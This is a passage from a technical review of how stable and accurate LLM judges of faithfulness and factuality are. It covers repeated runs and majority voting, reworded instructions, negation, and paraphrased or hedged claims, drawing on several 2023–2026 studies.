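| 95% | 9.5% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 32% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 55% | 49.5% | 57.5% | 59.3% |

If a judge returns "supported" on 55% of runs, even 51 runs would produce a "supported" majority only about 76% of the time. This is why Yagubyan's unstable questions needed so many runs. For such claims, recording the split or asking a person makes more sense than adding more runs. A team could run the judge three times on every claim and send only those with mixed verdicts for review. The repeated runs also provide a baseline for tests of reworded instructions, since some verdicts would change even if the instructions stayed the same.

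Taking the majority verdict from three runs improved accuracy for all three judges in the study by Haldar and Hockenmaier. On SummaC, with consistent and inconsistent summaries weighted equally, accuracy rose from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen. The gain was smallest for Qwen, whose verdicts varied least between runs.

Haldar and Hockenmaier also warn that turning off sampling harms accuracy. Without sampling, accuracy was 58.4%, 69.3% and 79.2%, clearly worse than the majority votes but within about one standard deviation of a single sampled run. Turning off sampling therefore loses the benefit of voting, but there is little sign that it makes an individual verdict less accurate.

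### What repetition can't correct

The calculation for the borderline claim did not take into account which verdict is correct. If the source doesn't support the claim, a single run is wrong 80% of the time, a majority vote of three runs 89.6% of the time, and a majority vote of five 94.2% of the time. Voting makes the judge's more frequent verdict even more likely, so it improves accuracy on claims the judge usually gets right and reduces it on claims the judge usually gets wrong.

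Averaging scores has the same limit. Let $b$ be the judge's constant error on an item and $\sigma^2$ the variance between runs. If the runs are independent, the expected squared error of the average of $n$ runs is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More runs shrink the second term and leave the first untouched.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small judge models running on local computers, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored 300 responses for general quality from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people scored the same responses.

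| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama was the more consistent judge, but its scores matched people's less well. Its scores for a response typically varied by less than a third of a point between runs but were on average 23 points higher than people's, so averaging more runs could barely reduce the gap.

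Subtracting 23 points from every score wouldn't solve the problem either, because the low correlations mean that the judges also rank the responses differently from people. Their errors varied from one response to another but recurred each time they scored the same response. Both judges did better on factual questions, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68, than on the full set. These are small, older models judging the output of an even weaker one, GPT-2, so the gap may be a different size for current judges.

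Larger studies of other tasks have found similar biases. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 shifted the average severity of 11 essay-scoring judges by no more than 9 points in 1,000. The judges were consistently strict or lenient, and the paper concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". To find such a bias in a faithfulness judge, a team has to compare the judge's verdicts with carefully checked labels. Votes from other judges can help only if they don't share the bias.

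## Does the verdict change when the judge's instructions are reworded?

There are usually several reasonable ways to word an automated judge's instructions. If the verdict depends on which wording a team chooses, the score partly reflects that choice. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges from eight developers for this effect.

In their factuality task, a judge reads a statement and decides whether it is true. The 250 statements come from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, and half of the statements are false. One pair of instructions reads:

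- "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only."
- "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

The statement itself stays the same. There are five wordings in all, and each statement comes with two of them.

### Separating the wording from the noise

Some verdicts would change even if nobody touched the instructions. Each judge therefore receives each statement four times, twice with each wording. The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of statements that get the same verdict under both wordings:

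$$\text{JSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta(v_i^A, v_i^B)$$

Here $N$ is the number of statements, $v_i^A$ and $v_i^B$ are the verdicts on statement $i$ under wordings A and B, and $\delta$ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Despite its name, a high score means low sensitivity. $\text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$ is the same share when the wording is merely repeated. The main result is the difference:

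$$\Delta\text{JSS} = \text{JSS} - \text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$$

A negative value is the agreement that rewording costs, beyond what the judge loses anyway when it runs again.

On factuality, the average loss was 0.057, meaning that rewording changed about six more verdicts per 100 statements than repetition did. Bellibatlu and colleagues treated developers rather than models as independent evidence, because models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. This gives a 95% interval for the loss of about 0.03 to 0.09.

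The loss was much larger, 0.181, when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Most of the gap comes from the scale. When the researchers merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss fell to 0.074. (Yagubyan's judges of general quality also moved a lot, with a different majority verdict on about a quarter of the questions after a rewording.)

The average hides large differences between judges. The table shows some of the factuality results.

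| Judge | Same verdict after rewording | Same verdict after repetition | ΔJSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.0% | 99.2% | −0.012 |
| Magistral Small | 80.4% | 94.4% | −0.140 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (version 0731) | 88.8% | 90.0% | −0.012 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, called directly | 95.6% | 100% | −0.044 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, inside agent software | 90.0% | 91.0% | −0.010 |

When the instructions were reworded, Gemma, a Google model, changed its verdict on five of the 250 statements, and Magistral, from the French company Mistral, changed its verdict on 49. Magistral also changed about 14 verdicts when the wording stayed the same, so about 35 of its changes can be attributed to the rewording.

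### When the subtraction misleads

DeepSeek V4 Flash changed 28 verdicts after a rewording and Gemma changed five, yet the two are equally steady by ΔJSS. DeepSeek's score looks good only because it also changed about 25 verdicts when nothing was reworded.

A little algebra shows why noise has this effect. Suppose a judge answers YES to a statement with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under the other, and the runs are independent. Two runs with different wordings agree with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. Two runs with the same wording agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ or $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Subtracting the average of these last two from the first gives

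$$\Delta\text{JSS} = -(p-q)^2$$

If a rewording moves the probability of YES from 0.6 to 0.4, the expected loss of agreement is only 0.04, because two runs with the same wording already disagree 48% of the time. If the judge always gave its more probable answer, the same shift would turn YES into NO every time, and the loss would be 1.

The two rows for Claude Haiku are an example of this. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran the model once through a direct connection at temperature zero and once inside agent software, which sent the statements in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. Inside the agent software, Haiku's verdicts agreed less often across wordings, but ΔJSS improved from −0.044 to −0.010 because agreement between repeats of the same wording fell even more.

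The researchers therefore disregard any result with repeat agreement below 0.90. They chose that limit after a faulty setting in a trial run lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and hid the entire effect. On factuality, the limit excludes one judge, Qwen3.8 27B, which gave no usable answer to 11% of the requests. The average is the same with or without that judge. DeepSeek V4 Flash, at exactly 0.90, is included. A reader choosing a judge should look at both kinds of agreement before the difference.

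### Do the two instructions ask the same thing?

A changed verdict counts as instability only if the two instructions ask for the same decision. Bellibatlu and colleagues used software to check that the instructions in each pair request the same labels, in the same direction, and name the same quality. Nobody independently rated whether the paired instructions mean the same thing, and the researchers acknowledge that they assume it. Someone might call "Paris has two million residents" factually correct but not quite accurate, even though the two terms look interchangeable, and a judge that drew the same distinction would get a lower stability score.

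The design has other gaps. Each statement comes with only one pair of wordings, so the results can't show which wording is the most stable. None of the judges is an OpenAI model. Most importantly for faithfulness, the factuality task has no source document, so the judge has to rely on what it learned in training. A judge given the evidence may be more or less easily swayed by the wording.

*JudgeSense* also replaces an earlier version that was withdrawn after review. That version had only 75 items, which were written into its code but described as taken from existing benchmarks. One of its factuality instructions asked whether a response contained errors, so NO meant "accurate", while in the other instructions YES did. When this instruction was paired with another, a judge that answered both correctly appeared to contradict itself. The rate of changed verdicts on these pairs was nearly identical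 for every judge, which pointed to a fault in the benchmark, since real instability would vary from model to model.

### Tests on faithfulness to a source

Few studies have reworded the instructions for judging faithfulness to a source. The most direct test is *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026). Five models, run at a temperature close to zero, used a five-point scale to rate how well answers to questions followed from the evidence supplied. Each model used an original instruction and four rewordings written by Claude 3 Opus.

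Across the five wordings, Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.69. It was 0.90 for Kimi K2.5 but 0.55 for GPT-4o and 0.57 for Llama 3.3. When the researchers repeated identical instructions five times, on a sample of 100 items per model, kappa was 0.89. Rewording therefore clearly made verdicts less consistent for most of the models, though less so than when the models rated answers for correctness against a reference answer, where kappa averaged 0.47.

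Fleiss' kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement, so some of the fall from 0.89 to 0.69 may come from small shifts in score that would never turn "supported" into "unsupported". For the same reason, it can't be compared with the 0.057 from *JudgeSense*, which counts changed verdicts on a yes-or-no question.

Subasic and colleagues had three annotators rate each pair of instructions for equivalence, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. This is better evidence of equivalence than *JudgeSense* has, but some of the instructions could still differ in meaning.

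Subasic and colleagues then gave the reworded instructions to ten freelancers, found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80, and concluded that people are more consistent than automated judges. The comparison is weak because the human figure is an average over several tasks, not just faithfulness, and measures agreement between different people, whereas the judges' figure measures each model's agreement with itself. The freelancers' Krippendorff's alpha was also only 0.63, although the two coefficients are usually close. An earlier experiment that they cite offers a cleaner comparison. In it, paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between human annotators from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72. Wording evidently affects people too, though probably somewhat less than it affects most of these models.

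Sampling can change a judge's verdicts as much as rewording its instructions. At a temperature of 0.7, repeated runs with identical instructions had a kappa of 0.39, about the same as the average for reworded instructions across all the tasks in the study (0.40). A team that runs its judge at such a temperature would have trouble separating the effect of wording from that of sampling.

It is also hard to predict which rewordings will change the verdict. The study's instructions scored 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1 on a standard automated measure of similarity in meaning, yet agreement between the verdicts they produced ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.7. Verdicts did not agree more when the instructions were more similar, and no feature of the wording, such as giving the judge a role, consistently helped.

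Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made much smaller changes. They swapped a few verbs and adjectives for synonyms, added typing errors or inserted line breaks. Two of their tasks involve checking text against a source, to judge whether a summary is consistent with its article and whether a conversational reply is grounded in the facts provided.

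The method estimates a hidden quality for each text from all the scores it receives. For each version of the instructions, it calculates how much this quality varies among texts with the same score. It then measures how much that variation differs between versions, relative to its average, and treats a result of up to 0.10 as acceptable. On the consistency of summaries, four of seven judges met that standard, including GPT-4o at 0.05, but GPT-4o mini was far outside it at 0.92. On grounded replies, the result was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Qwen3 235B.

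This measure can miss a uniform shift in a judge's scores. If rewording the instructions made a judge lower every score by a point, the texts would stay in the same groups and the measure would barely change, even though many verdicts would differ. The results are therefore better evidence that some judges are unstable under trivial edits than that the others are stable.

More detailed instructions seemed to help. For grounded replies, the figure fell from 0.17 to 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.30 to 0.22 for Qwen3 235B, but it rose from 0.10 to 0.22 for Llama 4 Maverick. An older study, *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model* (2023), found that the accuracy of a small model, Vicuna-7B, varied a lot between prompts, but the prompts came from different earlier papers and may have differed in more than wording.

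None of these studies reports how often rewording the instructions changes a verdict from "supported" to "unsupported" when the standard stays the same. A team with a yes-or-no faithfulness judge needs this number most, and would have to measure it on its own data.

### Negated questions and reversed answers

The questions "Is the answer correct?" and "Is the answer incorrect?" call for the same decision, but a consistent judge gives them opposite replies. Researchers must therefore reverse the replies to one question before counting disagreements, a step that the withdrawn version of *JudgeSense* omitted. Even then, a disagreement may only mean that the judge said "yes" when its conclusion called for "no", or the reverse.

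*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined this in four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models judged whether answers to questions were correct, whether one text followed from another (entailment) and whether a response was safe. Entailment is the closest of the three to faithfulness, but the researchers left out pairs in which the first text neither supported nor contradicted the second. The test therefore didn't cover cases like the chatbot's remark about the world's fair, which the leaflet doesn't mention.

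They then negated the question or reversed the meaning of the replies, for example by telling the model to reply "No" if the answer was correct. They also tried to read the judgement from the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that represents its input before it produces a word. Using labelled examples, they found the direction in which the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers differ. The reversed instructions degraded this signal, when used on its own, about as much as they degraded the verdicts.

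The researchers compared hidden states for the same answer under different instructions, identified the few directions that changed with the instructions, and removed them from the signal. For each task, they found these directions without using any of that task's reversed instructions. The table compares the remaining signal with the model's verdicts. The scores are AUROC values, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (a correct answer or a text that does follow) ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

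| Instruction | Correctness: verdict | Correctness: internal signal | Entailment: verdict | Entailment: internal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" means positive | 0.788 | 0.818 | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Negated question | 0.665 | 0.802 | 0.627 | 0.827 |
| "No" means positive | 0.617 | 0.781 | 0.514 | 0.858 |
| "False" means positive | 0.593 | 0.787 | 0.510 | 0.858 |
| "0" means positive | 0.769 | 0.809 | 0.738 | 0.852 |

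On correctness, the four changed instructions lowered the verdicts' AUROC by 0.127 on average, but the internal signal's by only 0.024. On entailment, the verdicts were close to chance when "No" or "False" had to stand for a positive judgement, while the internal signal hardly got worse. The models' internal signal therefore still contained information about the right answer that their verdicts did not reflect.

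Halfway through the models' layers, even the uncorrected signal was nearly the same for the ordinary, negated and reversed instructions. It deteriorated only in the later layers, closer to where the models produce their replies.

Jang, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that reading a judgement from a hidden state doesn't prove that the model uses it. The models were also small and had to answer almost immediately. A current model that can reason before it answers would probably do better with a reversed code, but the study didn't test one.

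Prompts should use "yes" to mean "supported", which is an easy rule to follow. Many prompts for detecting hallucinations do the reverse, using 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one. With digits, the reversal lowered the models' scores slightly on correctness (from 0.794 to 0.769) but more on entailment (from 0.833 to 0.738).

### When the new instruction sets a different standard

Some changes to an instruction look like rewording but alter what counts as a good answer. Choi and colleagues therefore made only small edits. They regard a full reformulation as a new measuring instrument that needs its own tests.

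Two published prompts set very different standards for faithfulness. Under the prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a summary sentence is faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially implies every factual claim in it. The prompt also includes the instruction "when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful." In *Play Favorites* (2025), an answer is unfaithful only if it clearly contradicts the context, or if the task requires it to be based on the context and it isn't. For other tasks, the model may draw on its own knowledge, even if nobody can verify it.

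Both prompts would reject the remark about the world's fair in a summary of the Eiffel Tower leaflet. If a visitor had asked about the tower and the leaflet happened to be available, the lenient prompt could accept the remark while the strict one would still reject it, so a judge that gave different verdicts under the two prompts would be following its instructions.

The clause about doubt also moves the threshold. Suppose a judge is 60% confident that the source supports a sentence. It should answer "faithful" if asked for the more likely label, but "not faithful" if told to reject whenever it is in doubt, even though its assessment of the sentence and the source is the same in both cases.

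Whether to allow common knowledge is probably the most important of these choices. The verdict on Jack Nicklaus's green jackets depends on it, and about 9% of the sentences in VeriGray depend on outside knowledge in the same way. If the instructions changed from forbidding that knowledge to allowing all of it, a perfect judge would agree with its earlier verdicts on only about 91% of the sentences, and complete agreement would mean that the judge had ignored the change.

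Changing the standard a judge applies can improve its agreement with human labels if the new standard is the one the annotators used. Valjakka and colleagues collected human labels of factual correctness. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the judge agreed more with those labels when prompted to assess factual correctness instead of faithfulness.

A judge can also look worse because the new wording changes the standard it applies. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had three older models compare 100 answers to TruthfulQA questions with reference answers. One version of the prompt added a definition under which claims that are true only within a belief system, such as "Libras have friendly personalities", count as false. Agreement with the human labels fell for all three judges, and for Mistral 7B kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.56. The human annotators scored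 the answers on relevance and on agreement with the reference answer, so part of the fall may reflect the new definition rather than poorer judging.

But not every change in that study can be explained this way. Mistral 7B also changed 18% of its verdicts when the researchers stopped asking for an explanation but kept the same definition of a correct answer. Repeating the original prompt five times had produced no changes, so noise is an unlikely cause.

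Researchers can separate the effect of a prompt's wording from the effect of the standard it sets by varying the two independently. Valjakka and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini by writing a terse and a structured prompt for each of their two criteria. Changes in verdict between the two prompts for one criterion reflect the form of the prompt, and changes between criteria in the same form reflect the standard. To check whether the verdict should change with the criterion, they would also need two human labels for each answer, one under each criterion, because a single label can't be the right answer to both questions.

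## Does the verdict change when the judged text is reworded?

Two chatbots can give the same answer in different words, and a reliable judge would give both the same verdict. Researchers test this by rewording the claim, while keeping the instructions and the source fixed, and checking whether the verdict changes. The test is fair only if the new wording means the same as the old, and people often disagree about whether it does.

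### Did the meaning stay the same?

Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, had a language model rewrite claims from scientific papers, with instructions to change the style but not the facts. Four of the researchers then checked 282 of the rewrites, each shown beside the original with the changed words highlighted. In 81.8% of their judgements, they decided that the two had the same meaning.

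Two people judged 109 of the rewrites and agreed on 79% of them, with a kappa of 0.25 and an AC1 of 0.71. Wu and colleagues attribute the low kappa largely to skewed labels, but the annotators did often disagree about which rewrites changed the meaning. The published figures imply that both saw a change in 7 rewrites and only one did in another 23. When one annotator saw a change, the other agreed only 38% of the time. The annotators also had different standards, with one reporting a change in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%.

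The guidelines gave annotators a sensible test. Two versions differ in meaning if any possible evidence would support one but not the other. By this test, "20% better" and "approximately 20% better" differ, because a result of 19.8% supports only the second. But the guidelines also list "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as equivalent, although a method that won four out of five comparisons would fit the second better than the first. An annotator who applied the test strictly would disagree with one who followed this example.

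The 81.8% also overstates how well the cautious rewrites kept the original meaning. Wu and colleagues first removed the 26% that put a hedge such as "roughly" just before a number, a unit or a comparison. Annotators then judged a sample of the rest, and approved the rewrite in 78% of their judgements. If every removed rewrite had changed the meaning, only about 58% of all the cautious rewrites would have kept it.

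### Eleven judges of scientific claims

Each claim came with two images: the original table or figure, which supported it, and an altered copy, which refuted it. Eleven vision-language models, which read images as well as text, judged the claim against both. All had downloadable weights and between 2 and 38 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models might behave differently. Each model gave a verdict ten times, reasoning before each one. Wu and colleagues treated the share of "support" verdicts as the model's probability of "support" and applied a cut-off of 0.5 to get a final verdict.

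They reworded the claims in five ways, and in two further tests they only inserted a single word. The table gives the share of final verdicts that changed, averaged over the eleven models.

| Change to the claim | Verdicts changed, supporting image | Verdicts changed, refuting image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the grammar | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| Improve the fluency | 7.5% | 9.9% |
| Match the style of a conference | 8.4% | 10.6% |
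| Impress reviewers | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| Sound more cautious | 9.2% | 13.0% |
| Insert a decorative word, such as "noteworthy" | 6.4% | 8.0% |
| Insert a cautious word, such as "approximately" | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Individual results ranged from 2.4% for Gemma 4 31B, after one cautious word was added, to 16.8% for Qwen3-VL-2B, after the text was rewritten for fluency.

Some of these verdicts would have changed even without rewording. If a model returns "support" in 60% of runs, a second batch of ten runs will produce a different final verdict more than a quarter of the time. Wu and colleagues don't report how often verdicts changed when the claim stayed the same, so readers can't subtract this noise the way *JudgeSense* did for reworded instructions. The nearest thing to a baseline is inserting a decorative word, which should hardly affect the verdict. Cautious rewriting changed verdicts more often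 than that, by about 3 percentage points with supporting images and 5 points with refuting ones.

Accuracy barely changed. Wu and colleagues compared accuracy before and after a change 154 times and found only ten statistically significant differences, two of which were improvements. However, cautious rewriting raised the probability of a "support" verdict for all eleven models, by an average of 4 percentage points with supporting images and 6 with refuting ones. When the image refuted the claim, a single cautious word was enough to raise the probability for all eleven. Rewriting to impress reviewers made six models less likely to accept claims that the image supported.

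Wu and colleagues attribute the stable accuracy to the models' confidence. Most probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so a shift of a few points rarely moved a claim across the cut-off. Offsetting changes in the verdicts probably helped too. A judge that becomes more lenient accepts more false claims but also more true ones, so its accuracy can stay the same.

A judge can also give stable verdicts because it makes little use of the evidence. The smallest InternVL3 model changed only about 5% of its verdicts on supported claims when the claims were reworded. But its verdict was "support" 84% of the time when the image supported the claim and 81% of the time when the image refuted it, and it was correct with both images for only 4% of claims.

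A consistent shift matters more for a score than for a single verdict. Suppose that 20 of a chatbot's 100 claims are false, and that Gemma 4 31B checks each claim once, with the same average probabilities of rejecting a claim as in this study. It would reject about 20 of the claims as originally worded and 17 after a cautious rewrite. The chatbot's measured error rate would fall by three percentage points even though its claims were no more accurate, which could be enough to rank it above a chatbot that words its claims less cautiously.

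### Is it a mistake to accept a hedged claim more readily?

A judge is sometimes right to change its verdict when a claim is reworded. If one claim implies another, the second can't be less probable than the first. "46.6% of participants" implies "about 46.6% of participants", so a rational judge should give the hedged version at least as high a probability.

When an image refutes a claim, whether hedging the claim should change the verdict depends on how far off the claim is. If the altered table shows 46.1%, "about 46.6%" is a fair description and "support" is a reasonable verdict. If the table shows 21%, the claim is still wrong with the hedge. Wu and colleagues kept the original labels after rewriting, so their figures count "support" as an error in both cases.

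Imprecise numbers account for only part of the effect. When Wu and colleagues removed the rewrites with hedges before numbers and comparisons, the shift for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, fell from 6.2 to 5.5 points with supporting images and from 4.5 to 4.4 with refuting ones. Some of the remaining shift may come from words such as "seemingly", which describe the writer's confidence and don't change what the table must show to support the claim, so a judge that accepts a refuted claim because of such a word is making a mistake.

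Rewriting can also change several things at once. In the paper's most striking example, Qwen3-VL-8B gave no "support" verdicts in ten runs on the original claim, but nine in ten after a cautious rewrite. The original compared bacteria in clinical samples with "cultures by media", which is hard to follow. The rewrite replaced "indicated" with "suggested", but it also made clear that the comparison was with bacteria "identified through culture media", and the clearer grammar may have affected the verdicts more than the hedge did.

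Whether a hedge should change the verdict also depends on the question. Chen and colleagues test whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence, and removing a hedge makes such a claim stronger, so it should affect the verdict. A judge that ignored hedges would look insensitive in their study, although the same behaviour would count as stability in the other.

Older judges reacted to hedges in the opposite direction. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers and had five models compare them with reference answers. Of the GPT-4 answers that people had marked correct, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% in plain form but only 73.7% when hedged. Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception and accepted slightly more of the hedged answers. Hedging barely changed the accuracy of human judges,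 which was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

The two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of hedge. "Roughly 13%" is true of a wider range of values than "13%", while "I'm not sure, but it was Watson and Crick" gives the same answer and adds only that the speaker is unsure. Some of the added phrases were stronger, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a judge might take as a refusal to answer. But the instruction was to judge correctness, so most of the extra rejections were mistakes.

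Tone can sway people too. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that assertive wording affected how human annotators marked errors in models' output. The people who ignored the hedges had a reference answer, which probably made tone easier to disregard.

### Copied words and harmless edits

Other studies suggest that judges are more sensitive to wording than the scientific claims imply. Godbole and Jia examined how the accuracy of five judges (three MiniCheck classifiers and two GPT models) varied with the overlap between claim and source. They measured overlap with ROUGE-2 precision, the share of the claim's adjacent word pairs that also appear in the source.

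The Eiffel Tower leaflet shows why word overlap is a poor guide to whether a source supports a claim. The leaflet contains nine of the ten pairs of adjacent words in the false claim "The Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars in Lyon", but only two of the six in the supported claim "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower".

In summaries and long answers, the judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most words with the source. They also wrongly rejected supported claims more often when the claims shared few words with the source. A model that paraphrases its source could therefore score lower than one that copies it.

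But Godbole and Jia compared existing claims without rewording any, so their result shows where judges fail but can't show that the wording caused the failures. A claim that shares few words with its source often requires more inference, and an error in a mostly copied sentence may be a single wrong name. Both would be hard to judge even for someone who ignored word overlap.

The earlier *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) did edit the text. It used faulty summaries that human annotators had minimally corrected, and had GPT-4 paraphrase, simplify or otherwise reword the faulty versions without fixing the errors. A good judge would give the corrected summary a higher score than the original and the reworded summary the same score.

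Several of the six judges failed this test. Harmless edits changed the scores of some specialised models at least as much as the corrections did. Most of the judges also gave a faulty summary a higher score when an unrelated sentence copied from the source was added, and the increase was often as large as for a real correction. GPT-4o mini with a judging prompt performed best. It consistently gave higher scores for the corrections, and its scores usually changed little after harmless edits.

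MiniCheck and another classifier, UniEval, also often gave a sentence a lower score when it was reworded with negation that preserved its meaning. For example, "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" was reworded to say that the author "did not realize" that the test "was not on the day they thought". A reader would probably find the reworded version harder to understand too.

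These were changes in scores, so we can't tell how many would have crossed a cut-off and changed the verdict. GPT-4 also wrote the harmless edits, and Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge that a few may have introduced errors. The closest comparison for verdicts is *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (Verma, Lal and Van Durme, 2023), which paraphrased examples from a test of whether one text implies another. The models of the time changed 8% to 16% of their predictions, broadly similar to the rates for the vision-language models.

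### What happens when "not" is added

Adding "not" to a claim usually reverses its meaning, so a judge should change its verdict. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (Seo, Moon and Lim, 2025) tested whether judges could do this. GPT-4o inserted "not" into answers, dialogue replies and summaries so that true texts became false and false ones became true. All 1,950 pairs in the final dataset passed automated checks and a manual inspection.

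Four small models then judged the texts, and all of them wrongly labelled too many true negated texts as hallucinations. On one part of the dataset, Mistral 7B flagged 578 of about 600 false negated texts but accepted only 39 of about 600 true ones. Llama 3 8B flagged 422 of the false texts and accepted 186 of the true ones. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help.

Some of these rejections may have been correct as judgements of faithfulness. A source supports the negation of a claim only if it contradicts the claim itself. The leaflet doesn't mention whether the tower served as the entrance to a world's fair, so it supports neither the claim that it did nor the negation. Seo, Moon and Lim required every pair to have opposite labels and told GPT-4o to keep the texts in line with real-world facts. A strict judge of faithfulness could therefore reject both versions of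 some claims and lose a mark for it.

Still, that is unlikely to explain why a judge rejects more than 90% of the true texts. The models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and there is no comparable test of current large ones. A team that uses a small model as a judge should check it on statements such as "The study found no effect", which are common in medical and scientific writing.

### A test kit with a paraphrase check

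*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the research organisation RAND that lets teams run such checks on their own judges. It takes a set of responses and generates variants that are paraphrased, longer, shorter or differently spaced, as well as some that should receive a different label from the original. A person can review every variant before it goes to the judge.

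Dev and colleagues tried the tool on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. A judge passes an item if its verdict matches the expected one. The table gives the average pass rates for paraphrases and for exact copies.

| Task | Paraphrased response | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| Score student essays from 1 to 6 | 60% | 38% |
| Detect harmful content (HarmBench) | 72% | 68% |
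| Detect dangerous assistance (FORTRESS) | 58% | 83% |

Only the last task looks like evidence that paraphrasing hurts. On the essays, the judges did better with paraphrases than with exact copies, which makes little sense as an effect of wording. The samples had only around ten items per benchmark. If a judge passes six items out of ten, its true pass rate could be from about 26% to 88%.

The pass rate also depends on both accuracy and stability. A judge that always gives the same wrong verdict fails every time, even though rewording doesn't affect it. To measure the effect of rewording alone, a team would have to compare the judge's verdict on each paraphrase with its verdict on the original. None of the tasks involved faithfulness or factuality, so the tool is currently more useful for this question than the results are.

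### Why do the results differ?

The kind of evaluator seems to explain part of the difference. In the study by Ramprasad and Wallace, harmless edits changed the scores of specialised classifiers more than those of a prompted general model. The vision-language models were also general models, and they reasoned before each verdict. Taking a majority over ten runs also removed some of the random variation of a single run.

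But Godbole and Jia found the same overlap pattern in their GPT models as in the classifiers, so the kind of evaluator isn't the whole explanation. Model size doesn't fully explain the differences either. Larger models were mostly less sensitive to expressions of doubt, yet in the Qwen3-VL family the larger models reacted more strongly to cautious and persuasive rewriting. Wu and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and sensitivity across all eleven models.

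The tasks differ too. A scientific claim about a table often depends on a number or a comparison, which a change of style doesn't alter. The judge also reads the evidence from an image, so it has fewer sentences to match against the claim. A judge of a news summary can match many of its phrases against the article, and whether a paraphrase is faithful can depend on a small difference in meaning.

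The outcome measures make the contrast look larger than it is. Overall accuracy hides changes that cancel out, while a raw score reflects every small change. The share of changed verdicts matters most for a single claim, and on that measure the results for scientific claims aren't especially reassuring. A direct comparison would give classifiers and general models the same reworded claims with text sources, and repeat the unchanged claims as a baseline.

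### Does averaging over several wordings help?

If a verdict depends partly on wording, a judge could assess several paraphrases of a claim and average the results. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) tested this, mainly on multiple-choice questions, in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. Their method returns a set of possible answers large enough to include the right one about 90% of the time. They counted how many answers entered or left the set when the question's wording changed.

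When a small trained network turned the model's hidden states into probabilities, averaging over six wordings instead of using one reduced the average number of changed answers per question from 0.203 to 0.171, while accuracy stayed at about 80%. But with the model's own raw probabilities, averaging raised that number from 0.356 to 0.579. It also lowered the share of answer sets that contained the right answer from 91% to 86%.

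Most of the improvement came from the trained network, which raised accuracy on reworded questions from 66% to 80% before any averaging or training on paraphrases. A team with labelled examples might therefore gain more from training a better judge than from adding paraphrases.

Xin and colleagues also ran a small test on FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking. The model almost always returned a single verdict per claim, so the share of sets containing the right answer was effectively its accuracy. Rewording the claims lowered that share from 93.7% to 90.5%. Averaging the raw probabilities over paraphrases raised it only to 90.7%, and the full method with the trained network reached 91.2%. Generating and processing the paraphrases made the method 23 to 83 times slower than judging a single wording.

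The paraphrases may introduce errors. The annotators' judgements suggest that a paraphrase of a scientific claim has an 81.8% chance of keeping the claim's meaning. If the chances are independent, all five paraphrases of a claim will keep its meaning only 37% of the time. A majority vote can still give the right verdict when one or two paraphrases are bad, but under a rule that rejects a claim if any version fails, a single bad paraphrase can cause a wrong rejection.

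Averaging verdicts across reworded versions of a claim can't remove a bias that affects all of them, just as averaging across repeated runs can't. If a chatbot's claim contains "roughly", faithful paraphrases will contain a similar hedge, and a judge that is too lenient with hedges will be too lenient with all of them. A version without the hedge would avoid this problem, but it would make a different claim.

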